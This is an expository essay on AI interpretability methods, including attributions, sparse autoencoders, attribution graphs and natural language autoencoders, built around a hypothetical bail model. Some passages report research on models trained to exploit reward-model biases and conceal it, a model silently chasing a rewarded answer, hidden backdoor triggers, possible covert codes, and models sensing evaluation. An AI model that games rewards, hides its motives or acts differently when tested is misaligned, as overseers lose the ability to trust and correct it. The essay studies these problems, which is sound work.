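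| Missed dates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score from network A | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Score from network B | −1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose both networks give a defendant a score of 3 with his two missed dates and −1 with none. Measured against a baseline of none, the missed dates' share of the score is 3 − (−1) = 4 in both networks. With one fewer missed date, his score would fall to 1 in network A but rise to 5 in network B. Someone who sees only the share of 4 can't tell whether one fewer missed date would lower or raise his score.

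Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any case, any input and any two patterns of behaviour near that case. As a result, every test that relies only on the shares obeys this limit:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects a pattern when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it reports no pattern when there is none, each measured for the network on which the test does worst. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit. The proof requires a baseline that extends beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the case and a type of model that can behave differently further away. Ordinary neural networks can do this, but linear models cannot, so the shares give the right answer for them.

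This is another worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better than the ones in the proof. So the researchers trained small networks on five tables of data and three collections of images. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. These results suggest that the problem in the theorem also affects trained networks. None of the networks was a language model, though, so the experiments don't settle how attributions perform on case files.

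Bilodeau and colleagues' solution is to run the network many times. In one example with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Answering the defendant's question about having one fewer missed date takes only one run.

### When methods disagree

Explanations can also differ between networks that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps for networks that classify heart recordings. The networks were trained on the same data for the same task and differed only in the random numbers used to start training, yet the average correlation between their maps was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

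Some of this instability may be unavoidable. If steady housing and steady work nearly always go together in the training data, one network might rely mostly on housing and another on work, with the same accuracy. A ranking that is faithful to each network will change when the developer retrains it. Declaring the two factors tied would keep the ranking stable but leave it incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in general that no ranking of such closely related inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Even if the defendant is correctly told that "housing was the main factor", that may not be true of the network's replacement next month.

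Another complaint is that attributions credit inputs that have no statistical link to what the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations among the methods that do this. For example, the number of hearings a court has scheduled might not by itself help predict who will appear, but a model could use it to work out what share of hearings a defendant has missed. If an attribution credits that number, it correctly shows that the model uses it, but a reader might wrongly conclude that people with more hearings are more likely to abscond.

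Much of the apparent disagreement between methods has a similar source. The two counterfactuals, the two LIME fits and the two sets of Shapley shares are all correct answers to slightly different questions about one small network. Whoever writes the explanation therefore needs to state the question, since omitting it can mislead readers even when the calculation is right.

### Was the decision wrong?

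A defendant may care more about getting the network's decision reversed than about how the network reached it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and a related method called Anchors give weak grounds for a reversal, even when they reveal something strange.

Suppose a court detains anyone whose chance of missing the next hearing exceeds 40%. A model estimates that chance, so a decision is wrong if the defendant's true chance is on the other side of 40%. Suppose also that a counterfactual explanation shows that the court would have released a 23-year-old defendant if he had been 24. Most people would expect two defendants who differ only by a year of age to get the same treatment. If they are right, the model has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be releasing the 24-year-old rather than detaining the 23-year-old.

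LIME has the same problem. If its weights imply, absurdly, that an extra missed court date lowers the risk, then under certain conditions the model must be inaccurate for some case near the defendant's. But most models are inaccurate somewhere, and the defendant's own estimate may still be on the correct side of 40%. Anchors finds conditions, such as "no fixed address", that almost guarantee a decision for similar cases. A lawyer might object that ten years of perfect attendance should outweigh that, but the conflict again shows only that some nearby decision is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues did not analyse every method, though they expect their conclusion to hold more widely.

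They name three kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal, including an input error that changes the output when corrected, such as two missed dates that a clerk entered by mistake, and evidence the model never considered, such as proof that the defendant was in hospital.

The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the developers could have produced 100 networks by the same process, and 40 of them would release the defendant while 60 would detain him. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the networks are wrong. If the inputs are accurate and nobody has grounds for preferring the network in use to the others, it is effectively a random pick from the 100, so the chance that it is wrong about him is at least 40%. Training 100 small networks is easy, but this test looks impractical for a model with 70 billion parameters.

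Defenders of explanations from outside the network can accept most of this argument. It applies to counterfactuals that a program chooses because they are close to the actual case. Correcting a record and running the model again is also a counterfactual test, and it can expose an error in the particular decision being explained. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves recommend giving people a limited number of such tests. Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, likewise proposes letting people query a model with their own counterfactuals.

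Another reply is to state what each explanation guarantees. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) recommends working out mathematically what a result implies and telling readers in plain language what they can and cannot conclude from it. A card for the small network might read: "These figures compare you with a person who has no missed dates and a fixed address. They do not show what would happen if you found an address."

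I expect both proposals to help more with direct tests than with attributions, since a card full of warnings may give the defendant little he can use. A language model also makes it easier to test the effect of a hospital stay. The small network has no input for one, but a lawyer can add a hospital letter to the case file the language model reads and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the lawyer will still have to argue before the judge that it should have.

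## How far can a decision be traced through the network's internal parts?

Editing a case file and rerunning the bail model shows which changes alter the recommendation, but it doesn't show how the model gets from the file to the answer. Researchers look for the steps in between by examining the activations inside the network and trying to work out what they represent.

### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

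The natural unit to start with is the neuron, which computes a single activation, like h1 or h2 in the small network. But a typical neuron in a language model is active on many unrelated kinds of text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as part of the likely explanation. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

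For example, a layer with only two neurons could represent three concepts like this:

| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed hearings | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0 | 1 |
| Rivers | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is active for both missed hearings and rivers, so neither label alone describes it. Each concept still has its own direction, which here means its own ratio between the two activations. But a text about missed hearings and cooking would also produce (1, 1) and look like a text about rivers. Such texts are rare, so this causes few errors. Researchers call a direction that appears to stand for one concept an internal feature, or a feature.

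### Labelling neurons with GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tried to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and find the 20 that make a neuron most active.
2. Show these to GPT-4, which writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
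3. Give GPT-4 only the description and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

According to OpenAI's own summary of the study, the vast majority of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Scores fell sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models. When they searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, the directions they found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison is biased toward the directions, since the search selected them for their scores, but it suggested that neurons were the wrong unit to describe.

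Even the best labels were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used new sentences to test 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) that scored at least 0.8. A neuron was active 64% of the time when a sentence contained something its label named, and when a neuron was active, its label covered the text that had activated it only half the time. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not to one about Thursday.

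Such labels could do well because the scoring method used ten passages, five that made the neuron most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". Random passages rarely mention 2001, so the label will probably get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL used these neurons as their labels suggested. In one type of test, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while a neuron's activation is replaced with the value it had in a sentence about a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. The researchers found no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles their labels implied.

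### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers now mostly label directions instead of neurons, and they often find the directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that they train on a language model's activations. It turns each list of activations x into a much longer list f, and then rebuilds x from f:

- f = ReLU(W1 · (x − b) + c)
- rebuilt x = W2 · f + b

W1, W2, b and c are the autoencoder's own parameters. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and training pushes most of them to zero by making this sum as small as possible:

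(distance between x and rebuilt x)² + λ · (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder could rebuild (1, 1) from "missed hearings" plus "cooking" or from "rivers" alone. The second term favours "rivers", which is correct except in the rare case of a text about both missed hearings and cooking.

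Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this sum rewards features that people can understand. A person or a language model has to label each feature afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. This is essentially Bills and colleagues' procedure applied to better units, and it still identifies only what a feature occurs with.

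*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows how misleading that can be. Munigety tested a small version of GPT-2 on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A sparse autoencoder found features that were far more active for one name than for the others, so they seemed to supply the answer. Yet after Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The most selective features also tended to have the weakest effects. This was a simple task on a small model, but the bail model could easily have a similar feature. A feature labelled "missed hearings" might be strongly active while the model processes the court record and have no effect on the recommendation.

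### From features to a chain of steps

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but an explanation of a decision also needs to show how one feature led to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note that a feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so tracing features through the neurons quickly becomes unmanageable. They use a transcoder, which takes the same input as one of the network's feed-forward components and approximates its output with a small number of active features.

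*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one. The paper's largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The researchers substitute it for the model's feed-forward components to create a "replacement model". To study a prompt, they add back the transcoder's error at each layer and fix the attention steps as they were in the original model. On that prompt, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors.

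An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the size:

A(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

The same calculation works for the small network. For the defendant with two missed dates and a fixed address, the contributions are:

| Target | From missed dates | From address | From h1 | From h2 | Constant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
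| h1 | 2 | −1.5 | – | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| h2 | 1 | 0.5 | – | – | −1 | 0.5 |
| Score | – | – | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

This graph has six arrows, not counting the constants. A language model's graph can have millions even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically removing about 90% of the nodes and losing 20% of the behaviour explained. The lost part could matter in a close case. In the small network's graph, for example, pruning h2, the weaker of the two contributions to the score, would change this defendant's result to "release".

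A pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers therefore group features that play similar roles and label each group, which leaves a diagram of perhaps a dozen boxes.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Changing the prompt wouldn't show which method it used, because a model using either one could answer "Sacramento" if Dallas were replaced with Oakland.

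The graph contained a two-step path. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both promoted "Austin". The graph also had direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised shortcut seemed to operate alongside the two steps.

After fixing their labels and groups, the researchers intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave answers that weren't capitals. Finally, they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

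The label "Texas" only summarises the texts on which those features are active. It would fit equally well if the features registered that the passage was about Texas but had no influence on the answer. The explanation is a stronger claim, that the model looks up the capital of whichever state this group of features represents. If so, changing the state the group represents should produce a particular wrong answer. If the model had still output "Austin", that would have been evidence against the explanation, however well the label fitted. The labels that Huang and colleagues examined had not passed a test of this kind.

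In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to pander to the known biases of reward models, which are systems that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was towards including chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for these biases contributed only weakly to the answer, and less than general features for recipes did. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". This might worry a court, because a defendant's postcode could have a similarly small but decisive influence on a bail recommendation.

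### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. Even in those cases, they say their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the remainder is hidden in the error corrections, which appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. A path that leads back to one of these nodes can't be traced any further. Without the corrections, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. That probably understates how often the two would agree on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues left out the tokens that the original predicted most confidently.

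The graphs also don't fully explain attention. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. This may not matter much for a sentence about Dallas. But in a 10,000-token case file, picking out two entries about missed hearings could be a large part of the model's work, and the graph wouldn't explain why the model picked them.

Long inputs and outputs are also hard to trace. The Dallas prompt has only nine words. The researchers' replacement models have roughly a hundred active features per token, so a 10,000-token file would have about a million, with hundreds of billions of possible arrows between them. Each graph also explains only one output token, so if the bail model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before "detain", tracing all of it would take 500 more graphs.

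These gaps make it hard to tell whether a factor missing from the graph played no part in the decision or was missed by the method. A prosecutor could not safely argue, for example, that a defendant's postcode played no part because the graph contains no trace of it. Lindsey and colleagues warn against similar reasoning about safety audits, because their method would quite likely miss the computation that mattered.

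### An explanation of the wrong model?

A more basic objection is that an attribution graph describes the replacement model rather than the original network. Šekrst and Geld argue that matching outputs cannot establish that the two models work alike, since different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The LessWrong post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* gives an example from a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The penalty for using many features encouraged this error. In the Dallas case, an equivalent mistake would be a graph with an arrow straight from Dallas to Austin and no Texas in between.

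The main reply is that researchers measure the effects of their interventions in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". If the graph had misrepresented the model's computation, the predicted changes would often not have appeared. Šekrst and Geld accept this but think it only reduces the problem, because the features the researchers manipulated still came from the transcoder.

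The interventions hold some activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so their agreement with the graph up to that point is guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's final answer, such as the one from Austin to Sacramento, as the most important evidence.

Another way to meet the objection is to trace the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using sentences where it had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They kept a selected group of neurons working normally and set all the others to their average activations. Then they calculated:

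faithfulness = (gap with only the group − gap with none) / (gap in the full model − gap with none)

The gap is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, and "none" means every neuron is set to its average. A result of 1 means the group alone preserves the model's full preference for the right form. With about 200 neurons, the result was close to 1, and reaching it with sparse autoencoder features took about the same number. The researchers also repeated the city, state and capital experiment without a transcoder, and found small sets of neurons that they could adjust to change the answer.

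This makes it less likely that the Texas step was a product of the transcoder, although the two studies used different models. Neurons are still hard to interpret, because a neuron that is important for choosing a verb can also respond to many other things, so someone has to find out what it contributes in each case. "Faithfulness" also has a narrower meaning here than in an explanation for a defendant. It measures how well part of a network reproduces the model's preference, not whether a description of that part in words is correct.

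### Automatic readings of the graph

A researcher may spend one to two hours on a graph, mostly labelling and grouping its features. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and found no automatic grouping method that met their needs. Language models have since taken over much of this work, at least for simple prompts.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts and then sort the descriptions into labelled groups. They tried this on graphs of Google's Gemma-2-2B answering 100 questions like the one about Dallas. In 97 of the graphs, GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activation made it more likely, so interventions as well as example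 texts supported the labels.

Researchers can also use the same method to search for mechanisms that nobody predicted. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia and had a second language model choose ten for human review. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the model was about to write "Fork" to continue a sentence about a highway that follows "the North". Features for rivers were active although the passage had not mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

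*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process and uses different evidence to label groups. For each group, the program calculates which words in the prompt activated it and which possible answers it promoted. One language model writes a description from these figures, and another tests the description by predicting the figures from it. The program recovered the Dallas mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B without human labelling.

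An experiment in *ADAG* also suggests a problem for long documents. In passages of up to 128 tokens, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the model's first three layers. More distant text became increasingly important in later layers. In a case file, the text that activates a neuron could be many pages away, so a label based on the nearby words might miss it.

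Automatic labelling also works less well on some kinds of computation, such as arithmetic. The labels in Patel and colleagues' study were too coarse to capture arithmetic mechanisms that researchers had already found by hand. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, Ameisen and colleagues had found that one path estimates the rough size of a sum while another works out its last digit. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The label "addition" would fit both paths without explaining how either works. A bail decision might also combine several considerations, and the label "criminal history" could be just as uninformative.

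A lawyer with a specific suspicion may not need a complete graph. Lindsey and colleagues expect that simpler tools can often test a hypothesis once someone has thought of it. An expert could look for features that respond to the defendant's postcode, suppress them and rerun the bail model on his file. If the recommendation changed to release, and suppressing other features to the same degree had no such effect, the lawyer would have good evidence that information about his postcode had influenced it. If the recommendation stayed at "detain", the expert might have missed some of the features.

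## Can a second model put internal states into words?

Someone has to label the internal features in an attribution graph, and a label such as "criminal history" is often too short to be useful. A language model could instead read a whole activation and describe it in sentences. In the bail model, an activation is the list of 8,192 numbers computed at one layer for one token. In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method for training a model to write such descriptions.

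### From numbers to text and back

The main difficulty is that nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no right answers to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get round this by training two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and a description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The process has four steps:

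1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation h at one layer for one token.
2. They give the verbaliser a fixed prompt that asks for a description. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and h replaces the numbers that would normally represent it.
3. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages.
4. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads these passages. A final linear step converts its own activation at the last token into the rebuilt h.

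The reconstruction loss measures the error, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares it with the error from always guessing the average activation:

- loss = average of (distance between h and rebuilt h)²
- FVE = 1 − loss / average of (distance between h and the average activation)²

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than using the average. The NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

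The small network gives some idea of what such a score can miss. Suppose a description of its two activations, h1 and h2, gives only the number of missed dates, and the reconstructor outputs the average activations for that number. Over the eight defendants in the table, the squared distances between the actual activations and their overall average add up to 9.5, and those between the actual and rebuilt activations add up to 3, so the FVE is 1 − 3/9.5, or about 0.68. (This omits the researchers' step of scaling all activations to the same length.) The description scores well even though it leaves out the address, which determines the outcome for anyone with one missed date.

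An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a token, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to continue them. The verbaliser then learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbaliser therefore first learned from another model's guesses, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduce unknown biases.

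The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The verbaliser writes descriptions and receives a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from them. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

This reward does not require readable English. The warm start was added partly because, in early runs without it, some descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose. To help keep the text readable, the researchers also use a KL penalty, which grows as the verbaliser's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start.

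The two models could still hide a private code in normal-looking sentences. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and found only small drops in FVE. Denamganaï (2026) got a similar result with an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, which people can also read.

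### A rhyme, a language and a hidden motive

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", ending the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before writing the second line.

The researchers tested this by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's own activation at that point. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd. One ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

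Adding "mouse" to an activation might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token and altered the activation to match. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random alteration, although the edit contained no instruction to write one. The behaviour was fragile, however, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

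NLAs can also suggest causes that nobody had thought of. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case the reply was in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so they suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

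The audit experiment used the model that recommended chocolate for soup, which researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Another language model, the auditor, had to find the motive behind the first model's odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model's activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have already contained some knowledge of the motive.

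### Invented details

One description from the rabbit experiment quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the prompt. Confabulations like this are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original texts. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training even as the FVE rose.

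Claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than claims about specific details. When a text was about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA got the subject right but named a source that the text did not include. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and not relying on single claims.

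A second model might describe the bail model's internal state as "Court record with two missed hearings; defendant named Harris; likely to abscond." The topic, a court record, is more trustworthy than the name, and a clerk can check both against the file. But "likely to abscond" is a claim about the bail model's own assessment, which the file can't confirm. The findings on reliability cover only claims about the text, so they may not apply to this one.

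Training does not remove false claims, even though they ought to make an activation harder to reconstruct. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

Denamganaï's experiments suggest why the pressure towards truth is weak. In each comparison, the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each of two descriptions, and the description whose rebuilt activation is closer to the real one wins. The original description of a conversation beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But against copies of itself with one claim made false, it won only 60.2% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

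In one such copy, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". On average, falsifying one claim while keeping almost the same words increased the reconstructor's error, measured as the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one, by 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

These results come from a single NLA, and the comparison with single false claims used only 35 conversations. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true, and tested false claims written by another model rather than ones the NLA had invented. Still, Lin and Chanin (2026) call confabulation a significant shortcoming of NLAs and ask for reliable tests that are hard to game. Their post, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, appeared on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts NLAs for two public models.

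### Asking about an activation

A lawyer who wants to know whether the bail model registered the defendant's postcode may get a description that doesn't mention it. She could ask an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training oracles on about a million examples for each of four models, including one the size of the bail model. The researchers know the answers to some of the training questions from the text, for example because they had told the model what topic to discuss.

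However, a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' test scores by about 10% in either direction. One pair of questions was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second names a possible motive, which an oracle could just accept. The order of the options may matter too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model thought it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then swapping the options and averaging the results, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

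Oracles also give made-up answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it described memorable brand names. These oracles were trained on a single narrow set of questions, so better training might reduce such errors. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes more varied conversations and activations from several layers and tokens, but lists hallucination and vagueness among current oracles' problems.

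Text inversion is a subtler problem. Activations contain a lot of information about nearby words, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and base its answer on that. Suppose it recovers "failed to appear twice" from an activation in the bail model. It might then report that the model classed the defendant as a flight risk, because most readers would conclude that from the phrase. The lawyer would be getting the oracle's inference from the file instead of the bail model's. A verbaliser can make the same kind of inference.

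Researchers can test whether a verbaliser finds information that isn't in the text by using models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives models with different secret words the same user message, so the message can't reveal which word a model is hiding. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers subtracted the original model's activations from those of the model with the secret and gave the difference to a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The NLA named the secret word for most of the models, so a verbaliser can find at least some information that isn't in the text. However, this method did worse than the best specialised methods at detecting a more general kind of misbehaviour.

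### Identifying without explaining

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser's output an explanation. Šekrst and Geld object that a text can be good enough to rebuild an activation without explaining anything. For example, a description of an activation in the bail model might read, "Mentions of missed hearings; the model is treating them as a sign that the defendant will flee." The first part identifies the activation by picking it out from all the others, while the second characterises it by claiming what it does in the network.

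The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. In that case, removing the second part, or changing it to "the model is treating them as clerical errors", would hardly change the score. Even if the second part does affect the rebuilt activation, the score only measures whether it brings that activation closer to the original. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the related point that the reconstruction test and the model can be sensitive to different things.

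Neither the deletion experiment nor Denamganaï's results settle the objection, because both tested only claims about the text. Denamganaï's results do make the objection more plausible, because a score that barely changes when a claim about the text is false seems unlikely to reveal a false claim about the model's processing.

The editing experiments are a stronger response. If the model had planned to rhyme with "rabbit", changing the plan should change the rhyme, and about half the time it did. Šekrst and Geld accept this result, but point out that the evidence comes from changing the model's activations and watching its output. The reconstruction score would have been just as high if the description had identified the same activation but been wrong about its role. This seems right, and it limits the objection to descriptions nobody has tested this way.

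Even a successful edit can leave an activation's role unclear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence about what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the altered activation carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as if its prompt had said that even numbers were penalised.

The same doubt would arise in court. Suppose an expert changes "a sign that the defendant will flee" to "excusable" in the explanation, alters the activation to match, and the model then recommends release. This shows that the model responds to such information when someone supplies it, as it might respond to a hospital letter. Suppressing the relevant part of the activation without adding anything would be better evidence that the original recommendation depended on that part.

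Šekrst and Geld propose a routine check based on the editing method. A researcher edits a claim about what an activation does and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and readers should treat the claim as unverified. If it does, the researcher can use the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model's activation and test the claim against the model's behaviour.

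Defenders of NLAs can point out that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give similar advice: treat the descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld think this advice fails where NLAs are most needed, because some hypotheses have no independent test. Their main example is whether a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of this belief in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was under 1% in real conversations, and on the tests it tended to fall when researchers made the prompts more realistic. But an activation that only reflected how artificial a prompt was would produce the same pattern.

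A court would often be better able to check a description. If the description suggests that the defendant's postcode counted against him in the bail model's decision, a clerk can change the postcode and run the model again. A claim that the model "doubts the employer's honesty" is harder to check, because removing the employer's letter would also remove the other information in it about the defendant.

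Denamganaï suggests rewarding NLAs for descriptions that favour true accounts over closely matched false ones. This could reduce false claims about the text. Applying it to claims about the model's processing would require training examples where someone already knew the truth about that processing, and nobody knows this for a real bail model.

### Information that may not go into words

A model may also use information that no verbaliser can express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that someone has trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger phrase appears in its input. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

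*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) examines which internal information Claude models can report. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the activations that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time. The J-space, as the researchers call it, consists of combinations of up to that many directions and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

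The J-space is a small part of the model's internal representation, but it largely controls what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. When they replaced the inside part with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the outside part.

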